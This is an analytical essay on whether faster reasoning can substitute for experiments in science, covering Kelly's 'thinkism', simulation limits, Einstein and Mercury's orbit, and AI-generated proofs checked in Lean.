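# Can intelligence expand knowledge without experiments? Reasoning, simulation and the choice of what to test

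## The dispute over thinking and experimenting

Scientists learn partly by reasoning and partly by testing, and the two go at very different speeds. A calculation may take a second, while a study of how mice age takes the lifetime of a mouse. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued for years over what would happen to science if the reasoning became vastly faster and better while cells, telescopes and particle colliders stayed as they are. Some expect rapid discoveries, while others expect that even a very intelligent machine would spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

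### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the second camp the word "thinkism" in a late 2008 post of that name on his blog, The Technium. It means the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. Kelly was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI designs a still smarter one, and so on, until AI can quickly solve technical problems of every kind. He imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who hopes to live long enough to benefit from it. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

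He repeated the argument, some of it word for word, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), and added a point about simulation. Put together, the two essays run roughly like this:

1. To find out how a cell ages, or what subatomic particles do, people need data that nobody has collected yet. Reading the whole scientific literature and contemplating it will not be enough.
2. Thinking about missing data does not produce the data.
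3. Many of the experiments that would produce it go at a pace set by their subject. Nobody can hurry the metabolism of a cell, and physicists have to build a collider before they can use one.
4. Simulation offers no way round this. A model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, so somebody still has to check it against the subject, at the subject's own speed.
5. Therefore a superhuman AI would not bring instant discoveries, and the world would often set the pace of its innovations.

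Kelly's conclusion is milder than the slogan. In 2008 he hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly, and by 2017 he was certain that it would. He granted that simulations help people narrow their options to the most promising paths. He denies that discovery would be "instant", but a tenfold acceleration would be compatible with everything on the list.

Kelly's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which he asserts more than he argues for. He may well be right that biologists lack the data to stop ageing, but whether the data are lacking varies from problem to problem. The premise about simulation is also weaker than it looks. Leaving something out of a model ruins it only when the omission affects the question being asked. Astronomers can compute in moments where the planets will be a century from now, using a program that ignores nearly everything about the planets except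 their masses, positions and velocities. Kelly writes that everything real makes a difference to some extent, which is true, but here the differences are too small to matter.

### What reasoning can save

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the objection under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They first concede a good deal, using the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

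If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Kelly suspects that thinking is a small part of science. If it were a fifth, even infinitely fast thought would make science only 1.25 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that the shares are not fixed, because good thinking makes some tests unnecessary. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Their supplement lists ways to avoid tests, and *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an answer on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, gives a similar list.

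The most ambitious item on both lists is to get more out of existing data. Both use the example of Einstein's general relativity, which already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong before astronomers confirmed it by photographing the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares think careful people could have accepted the theory on the Mercury evidence, and they regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for a civilization prone to hindsight bias and cheating. That description is fair, but it is also a fair reason to keep the rule until we find a reasoner who doesn't need it.

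*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, collects cases where people had the pieces but did not put them together. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. The essay also reports that half the respondents in one study recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they had seen Napoleon before and only had to pick him out from faces they already knew, which is much easier than learning a new face from 42 pixels.

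One can also reduce the time and effort that testing takes. One way is to look for a faster test that is about as reliable, or to run many quick, unreliable ones side by side. Another is to run several complicated tests at once and accept data that are hard to interpret, if untangling them is less work than running the tests separately. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each compound. AISafety.info adds that experiments at the scale of nanometres can be very quick because the distances are short.

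All this increases throughput, the number of results per year, more than it reduces latency, the time that one result takes. If a cell culture needs a month, running fifteen hundred in parallel still takes a month. AISafety.info notes that experiments can run in parallel only where choosing them does not depend on a long chain of earlier results. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as a historical example. It was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. This modest saving, about 13 percent of the time and 10 percent of the money, came from better methods and equipment for reading DNA, not from deducing the genome.

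A different tactic is to skip the test and build a device that would work under any of, say, the ten best hypotheses. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers did this when they gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one with Einstein's correction and one without. Space probes are a looser example. Sending a second one is expensive, so engineers put far more thought into the first and equip it with general-purpose instruments that they can direct from Earth. The tactic works only if one of the ten hypotheses is true and a single device can accommodate all ten without becoming useless.

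Finally, a simulation may replace some tests, as when software learns to steer a robot in a virtual world first. A reasoner who can survey many routes to a technology may also pick the one that needs the least experimenting. These are all real possibilities, but neither list includes an estimate of their combined effect. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but gives no evidence for the ratio.

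### Three questions and a cup of tea

Some of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. An *observation* is a measurement of a system that nobody has intervened in, such as reading the temperature of a cup of tea every minute. An *experiment* is a deliberate intervention in a system to see how it responds, such as putting a saucer on the cup to find out whether the tea stays hot longer.

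A *simulation* is a computation that steps a model of a system forward to predict what the system would do. A model of cooling tea, for example, could be the rule that every minute the tea loses 2 percent of the difference between its temperature and the room's. If the tea starts at 90 °C in a 20 °C room, applying the rule thirty times predicts a temperature of about 58 °C after 30 minutes. *Validation* means comparing a model's predictions with measurements that were not used to build it. If somebody worked out the 2 percent from Monday's cup, they would need measurements from a different cup, such as Tuesday's, to validate the model.

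By these definitions, the eclipse photographs of 1919 and the record of Mercury's orbit were observations, because nobody intervened in anything. So the favourite example of Kelly's opponents shows that knowledge can grow without experiments, but not that it can grow without measurements.

The cup example also illustrates three problems that people in this dispute tend to confuse. Someone who doesn't know how hot things cool has to find an unknown law. Someone who knows the law and wants to know the temperature in half an hour has to work out the law's consequences. Someone who wants to know how hot this cup is now has to learn a fact about a particular system. No theory of heat contains that fact, so someone must measure it or infer it from other evidence, such as a note of when the kettle boiled.

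Kelly's collider example concerns the search for unknown laws. His example of the ageing cell is different, because the physics and chemistry of a cell's molecules are largely understood. Biologists mainly lack facts about which molecules are present, in what amounts, and how they interact, and a practical way to compute the result. His remark that no AI could think its way to a working fusion reactor in a day is largely about the consequences of known laws.

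Intelligence should help to different degrees with working out consequences, learning particular facts and finding laws. Working out consequences only requires thinking, so the limit is how much computation it takes. Particular facts can be inferred only as far as existing data contain traces of them. It is hard to predict how much intelligence would help with finding laws, because sometimes the decisive measurement has already been recorded, as with Mercury's orbit, and sometimes several theories fit all the existing data and only a new measurement can distinguish them.

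### How simulations fail

A simulation meant to replace an experiment can go wrong in several ways. The laws in the model may be wrong or incomplete. An open cup loses heat by evaporation as well as through its sides, so a 2 percent rule taken from a covered cup will make the simulated tea cool too slowly. Even if the laws are right, the computation may be too large. A program that followed every molecule in the cup would have to track nearly 10²⁵ of them. The starting state may also be unknown, because nobody measured the tea when it was poured.

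In a simulation of cooling tea, an error in the starting temperature matters little. If the simulation starts 5 degrees too hot, it is less than 3 degrees off after half an hour. Weather forecasts are harder, according to Kaj Sotala, who studies the risks of advanced AI. He writes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) that forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and that any initial imprecision grows as the forecast runs on.

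Suppose that errors double every two days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 64 times its starting size. That takes six doublings, or twelve days. If better instruments halve the starting error, the forecast lasts one doubling longer, or fourteen days. For it to last twenty-four days, the original starting error has to shrink to a sixty-fourth. In general, the forecast lasts *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*), where *d* is the doubling time, *E* the largest tolerable error and *e* the starting error. Each further extension of the same length requires dividing the starting error by the same factor again, and no amount of reasoning after the measurements are taken can supply the precision they lack.

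Forecasters can partly compensate for an uncertain starting state by running the model from many slightly different ones and reporting odds instead of a single outcome. But if the equations are wrong, the odds will be wrong too, so a missing law is a worse problem than an uncertain starting state.

In 2016, Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, drew a general conclusion about intelligence from this. In a passage that an early preprint of Sotala's paper quotes, he argued that beyond a certain horizon uncertainty dominates, so more computing power stops helping, which fundamentally limits anyone's ability to make intelligent decisions. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a related case with a mathematical model of a reasoning agent that can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself.

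Lawrence returned to the subject in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Lawrence points out that such an intellect needs laws, data and computation, the same three things whose absence makes a simulation fail. He wonders whether proving that one of them is irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace it, would prove such an intellect impossible, and says he doesn't know. He was less tentative in November 2025, when he called the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion, but he says the mathematics that might support the comparison is far from finished.

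Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them. His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events, where the top amateurs, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. The superforecasters had no secret data, and many spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. He also cites research suggesting that people can track about three causal factors in a mental simulation, whereas computer models handle thousands of variables.

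That seems a good answer to anyone who thinks human forecasters have already extracted everything useful from the evidence. It gives less support to the idea of doing without new evidence, since superforecasters also read the news, and the preprint quotes research in which experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasting. Sotala also seems to have grown more careful, since the revised version drops a sentence from the preprint's abstract to the effect that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice.

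Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, raised a more practical objection around the start of 2024 in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He was replying to a reader who had proposed that an AI could master real-world problems by practicing in a physics simulation, as the program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. Lee argued that chess is the same game on a computer, but designing a rocket that performs well in a simulation is a different and probably easier problem than designing one that works in reality.

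Lee accepts that simulation can be useful. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation well enough for it to solve a physical Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. Waymo, the self-driving car company, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. But the company needed the real miles to check and correct the simulator, which remained weakest where people are hardest to model, as when a police officer waves traffic through. Lee's account of what Waymo's cars could do is now dated, but his argument does not depend on it. A simulated invasion of Taiwan would be even less reliable, because planners cannot deduce the troops' morale from first principles or hold practice invasions to find out.

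Lee's rocket is his most interesting example because engineers already know the laws that govern how fuel sloshes in a tank. A simulation leaves out the sloshing only if its builders did not think to include it, but builders who overlook a danger in the rocket are likely to overlook it in the simulator too. A better reasoner might overlook fewer dangers, but nobody can say in advance how many would remain. A test flight reveals them whether or not anyone thought of them.

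### The ten cases

Kelly is most convincing on living cells and his critics on the orbit of Mercury, so an argument about science in general is unlikely to settle much. The ten cases below differ in what makes knowledge hard to gain. In mathematics there is nothing to measure, and in AI research the experiments themselves run on computers. For materials and fusion the laws are known, but it is hard to compute their consequences or to learn the exact state of the system. For cells and patients, facts are scarce and slow to gather. Findings scattered across published papers test how much can still be learned from existing data, and robot scientists test how much a good choice of experiment can save. The last two cases, a falling apple and a catastrophe caused by untested technology, are imaginary, but they are included because people on both sides keep arguing about them. The selection favours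 fields where somebody made a prediction and somebody else checked it, so it is not a random sample of the sciences.

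## A falling apple: how much can be inferred from little data

The first case, a reasoner with unlimited intelligence and almost no data, comes from *That Alien Message*, a short story that Yudkowsky published online in 2008. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, with a timing that only makes sense as seen from Earth. Each change is one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The stars stop after about a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells.

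The planet's best minds study this one picture for years and are left with two theories. Either the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern in which every cell changes according to simple rules about its neighbours. Ten years later a second grid arrives from the stars, and its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. After the third grid, physicists have to rework their equations of motion. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

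Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. In Newton's theory, masses pull on each other across space, while in general relativity they curve space and time, and the apple follows that curvature. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might even guess general relativity from a single frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

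He picks the third frame because one frame shows only where the apple is, two show how fast it is moving, and a third is needed to see that it is speeding up.

Measurement matters more in the story than its moral suggests. A planet of geniuses thinks for years and still has two theories, and they can choose between them only when new data arrives. Much later, the humans obtain the aliens' physics papers and so benefit from experiments that others performed.

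### Counting in bits

If *N* hypotheses are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ *N* bits, because each well-chosen yes-or-no answer halves the list. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 hypotheses, and twenty for about a million. Suppose that every possible law of physics fits into 1,000 characters of 8 bits each. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such texts, nearly all of them gibberish, but 8,000 bits would be enough to identify one. An uncompressed frame from a modest webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. By this count, one frame would be more than enough to identify the right law, yet physicists have spent several centuries on the search.

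Yudkowsky acknowledges that the count is too generous and states its limits. Nobody can expect one bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it.

These limits take away most of the 7.4 million bits. If the apple falls in front of a wall, nearly every pixel in the second frame repeats the first. It takes about 18 bits to state which of the 307,200 pixels marks the apple's position, so three frames contain roughly 55 bits about its path. The other bits describe the wall, the lighting, the apple's skin and random noise from the camera's sensor.

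Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that would need infinite computing power. The reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that simpler hypotheses start out ahead. After seeing some data *D*, it compares hypotheses A and B like this:

log₂ (odds of A against B) = (*L*_B − *L*_A) + log₂ (P(*D* given A) / P(*D* given B))

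The first term is the advantage given to the simpler theory, and the second is the evidence. If A and B predict the same pixels, the evidence term is zero, however many pixels there are. So the number of bits in a frame matters much less than whether Newton's and Einstein's theories predict different values for any of them.

### What three frames leave open

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, reads Yudkowsky's sentence as two claims. The first is that a superintelligence that had seen only three frames of a falling apple would rank Newton's law of gravity among its top hypotheses. The second is that after one frame of an apple and one of grass, it would consider general relativity fairly likely. He admits that Yudkowsky may only have meant that it would invent the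 equations, as mathematicians invent geometries with no practical use. But random typing could also produce the equations, so he argues against the stronger reading.

He grants that the first images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns a little between frames, markings near its middle shift further than markings near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. That is enough to guess that a solid object is moving through three-dimensional space. But additional frames soon add little. Once someone has worked out the acceleration from twenty frames, the expected information gain from the twenty-first, meaning the average drop in uncertainty it would bring, is close to zero.

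Many laws also fit the same fall. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might carry some invisible charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation looks extravagant by comparison, since it requires something off screen about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. titotal adds that the apple and grass in his illustrations are computer graphics, made without using Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity.

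Einstein imagined a physicist in an accelerating elevator in space who cannot tell acceleration from gravity, and he built general relativity on that equivalence. A reasoner who suspected that no experiment could distinguish titotal's spaceship from a gravitational field would already have one of Einstein's starting points. I think that counts in Yudkowsky's favour, although it would take far more evidence than a falling apple to turn the suspicion into a well-supported principle.

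titotal's other argument is about size, and one of his figures needs correcting. Two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.01 / 0.25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

so each accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², which is more than ten times too small, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass. Alone in empty space the apples would meet after a little over a day, where he has five days.

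Even with the correction, the attraction between the apples is too small for the webcam to detect. A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, and in that time each apple moves about 3 trillionths of a metre towards the other, a small fraction of the width of an atom. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

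To tell whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the reasoner would have to detect that the apple's acceleration grows slightly as it nears the Earth. Over a fall of one metre, this growth shifts the apple about 50 nanometres from where constant acceleration would put it. If a pixel covers 2 millimetres, this shift is about 1/40,000 of a pixel.

Einstein's correction is far smaller. For a fall from height *h* it is of order *gh*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *c* the speed of light. For one metre this is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the two theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by less than a tenth of the width of a proton. The evidence term in the comparison is therefore effectively zero.

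So titotal is right about the reading he attacks. Three frames cannot make Newton's law of gravity likely, let alone Einstein's, and intelligence cannot change that because the pixels don't contain the information. The weaker reading, that general relativity would be among the hypotheses considered, still holds and is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. A reasoner that had worked through all the simple mathematics there is would have curved geometries among its hypotheses, and nothing in the frames would rule them out. But then the apple contributes very little, because general relativity was already a hypothesis before the first frame.

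How high Einstein's theory ranks on the list depends on how strongly simpler theories are favoured at the start. His equations fit on one line in the notation of curved geometry, and someone used to that notation might find them about as simple as Newton's. But a program that uses them to reproduce webcam frames also has to describe a planet, an apple and a camera. A cruder program could draw a red blob and move it downwards with constant acceleration. If the cruder program is only 100 bits shorter, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely, and only a reasoner with time to consider every theory would consider Einstein's.

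### How much data Einstein had

Yudkowsky's better example is Einstein. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, he and Soares admire Einstein for finding general relativity "from so little data". *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists his starting points as the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the equivalence of free fall and weightlessness, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Although this list is short, each item on it rests on a long history of measurement.

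The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun creeps slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this drift, but about 43 arcseconds per century were left over, an arcsecond being a 3,600th of a degree. (titotal's figure of 38 is an estimate from 1859.) According to general relativity, each orbit adds an angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and 415 orbits per century make 43 arcseconds. The shift in a single orbit was far too small for astronomers to notice. They knew about the drift because records of Mercury's position went back some two centuries.

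The equivalence principle also rests on precise measurements. It requires that an object's inertial mass (its resistance to acceleration) be exactly proportional to its gravitational mass, which determines its weight. Webcam footage might show this to within about a percent. By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in twenty million, using a specially built balance. His work was experimental, as were many of the measurements behind Maxwell's theory. Einstein did no experiments of his own here, but he relied on the results of a great many.

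Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks the data did little to push Einstein toward general relativity, but he concludes that language models cannot make the kind of leap Einstein made. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports, Zahavy argues that physics faced no crisis at the time. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers had blamed it on a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. He thinks an AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have added a planet too. In his view, Einstein got his axioms by imagining what a falling person feels, and a language model could probably derive the theory if it were given those axioms.

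Vulcan was still a sensible guess, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet caused the irregular motion of Uranus. They had to look through telescopes to learn that this kind of explanation was right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury. A smarter reasoner could keep both Vulcan and a new theory of gravity as possibilities, as in the formula above, and work out what each implied.

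Yudkowsky and Soares think that once Einstein had his theory, its match with Mercury's drift settled the matter for careful people. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a Science 2.0 article by a theoretical physicist, calls the match a very good "postdiction", since Einstein adjusted nothing to get the number, but says that physicists still wanted a real prediction. If a wrong theory could just as easily have given any value between 0 and 100 arcseconds, it would come within one arcsecond of the truth about one time in fifty. The match is therefore worth between five and six bits of evidence, which is respectable but not overwhelming. Einstein also knew the target, and a match means a little less when someone tries several theories against a known number. In 1913 he and Michele Besso had worked out Mercury's drift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18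 arcseconds.

General relativity was three and a half years old when the 1919 eclipse expeditions tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, but they count from 1911, when Einstein did not yet have general relativity. That year he predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, roughly what a Newtonian estimate gives. In 1915 he included the curvature of space and got about twice as much, which is the value the expeditions supported.

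Astronomers went to Crimea to photograph an eclipse in August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. Good pictures would have shown twice the deflection that Einstein then expected. However, he corrected his mistake without them, by thinking further about gravity and checking the result against Mercury's orbit. That is a better argument for Yudkowsky and Soares than the eight years.

They add that a faster civilization could have tested the theory in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites, which is true if it already had the rockets and the clocks.

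### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits, and Newton found the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network a similar problem. They simulated the orbits in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would be next. The network had 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

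The researchers then trained the network a little further, to predict the force on each planet. To see what law of gravity its predictions implied, they ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². For one sample of solar systems, the program produced cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Five samples gave five different nonsensical formulas. When the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

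The force depends on the planet's mass, which positions alone hardly reveal because a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. But Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two correct force values from each test system, which should have allowed it to fill in the missing constant. When they repeated the exercise with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the implied force fell off exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

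This shows that very accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the law. Training rewarded the network for correct positions, which a patchwork of rules of thumb can produce. I don't think it shows that the data were insufficient, since Newton worked from much less. The result is a problem for the view that understanding follows automatically from predicting enough data, but Yudkowsky's imaginary reasoner works differently, because it compares whole laws and favours the simple ones.

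Better starting assumptions can help. Vafa and colleagues point out that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and which assumptions would guide it towards the law. Choosing such assumptions is much easier when one already knows the answer.

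### Models trained on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade.

This is a far easier problem than the apple. The libraries of 1911 already contained Mercury's anomalous orbit, Riemann's curved geometries, special relativity and Einstein's first prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct value. The AI would only have to repeat the last four years of Einstein's work on general relativity. This problem is also a more useful test of Kelly's claim, because scientists have libraries and rarely have to work from data as sparse as three frames of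 a falling apple.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at a test of this kind. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English texts from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's question, since general relativity was famous by then, but they want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions like the helicopter or Turing's theory of computing machines.

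Their results so far are modest. They showed models trained on the old texts a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models wrote some correct programs, but all were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One model, given a routine that encodes a message by shifting its letters, produced the decoding routine by changing a plus sign to a minus.

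Keeping later text out of the training data is also hard. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a recent document may carry the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, later text must have got in. But a model that recalls few events from any period will appear free of leaks even if later text did get in. One modern footnote about Mercury might be enough to spoil a test on general relativity.

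A failure would be hard to interpret for another reason. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to find general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that it was weak at physics.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, where no later textbooks could leak the answers. If the systems found those laws but produced nothing comparable in real physics, the reason might be that the undiscovered theories are too complicated or impossible to test.

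Quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum physics, may already be in this position. Physicists have several candidate theories but, as Science 2.0's physicist points out, no experimental evidence to choose between them. In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added an 83-page proposal he had developed with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, as any candidate must. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if the proposal withstands their criticism, physicists will still need a measurement for which it and its rivals predict different results.

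## Mathematics: new knowledge without a laboratory

Physicists need a measurement to choose between theories of quantum gravity, but mathematicians can usually settle their questions without measuring anything. They start from agreed basic assumptions, called axioms, and try to derive a statement from them step by step. If every step is valid, anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the statement.

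A good example is a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős began working on in 1931. He wanted to know how small the largest number in a set of *n* whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is 7 instead of 8. Repeated doubling makes the largest number half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians later got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the factor multiplying 2ⁿ could never fall below some fixed positive number.

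In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that he was wrong and that the factor can be as small as anyone likes. According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the model worked offline, with algebra software and a library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It drew on earlier mathematicians' work but needed no new observations.

### How a proof checker guides a search

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. The program at its core that does the checking is the kernel. In the tests that Adamczewski and Bloom ran, an AI's search for a proof goes roughly like this:

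1. People write the conjecture in Lean and lock that version.
2. The AI proposes an argument. It can leave gaps, marked by a placeholder, to find out whether the plan would work if the gaps were filled.
3. Lean checks the text and reports any step that doesn't follow.
4. The AI repairs the step, fills a gap or drops the plan for another one. If the conjecture begins to look false, it can try to prove the opposite.
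5. Once the proof seems complete, a separate program called Comparator checks it from scratch. It accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the locked statement (or its opposite), uses nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel from beginning to end.

An AI can go round this loop thousands of times, and it matters a great deal that the final verdict is reliable. If a share *p* of its attempts are correct and the checker wrongly approves a share *f* of the flawed ones, the share of approved proofs that are correct is

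*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

If one attempted proof in 10,000 is correct, a referee who misses the flaw in 1 percent of bad proofs would approve about a hundred wrong ones for every right one. If that error rate is practically zero, the proofs that pass are right, so even a very unreliable author can produce reliable results.

However, the checker does not find proofs. Random typing would not produce a proof of a hard conjecture in the lifetime of the universe. A more intelligent author raises *p* enough to make the search feasible.

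Checking a formal proof takes little effort, but writing one can be laborious. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean. The original proof could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to derive it because it was missing from Mathlib, the shared library of theorems formalized in Lean.

Lean also checks only the statement in the file, so somebody has to confirm that it matches the problem mathematicians meant. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that experts found wrong statements or non-standard assumptions in some of OpenAI's published Lean proofs.

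A proof can also be valid without being new. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. Scientific American reports a milder case from August 2026, in which experts traced two of ten results announced by OpenAI to recent papers that the company had not properly cited.

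### What AI systems have proved so far

AI companies announce their successes but rarely their failures, so it is hard to tell how often an attempt works. Tom Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, the Manchester mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, tried to measure this. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

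GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved the conjecture about sums in this run, but that cost $405, so it didn't count. Further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five, and Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on computing to reach that total. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, 172 attempts produced nothing, since even a perfect checker is little help without a workable idea.

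In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a newer, unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Experts still need to referee any manuscript without a formal proof, however good the model's record. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of the list in about two months, but it isn't comparable with Astra's 3 percent, which came from single attempts on a fixed budget.

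OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer, as it does for each of the six other Millennium Prize Problems.

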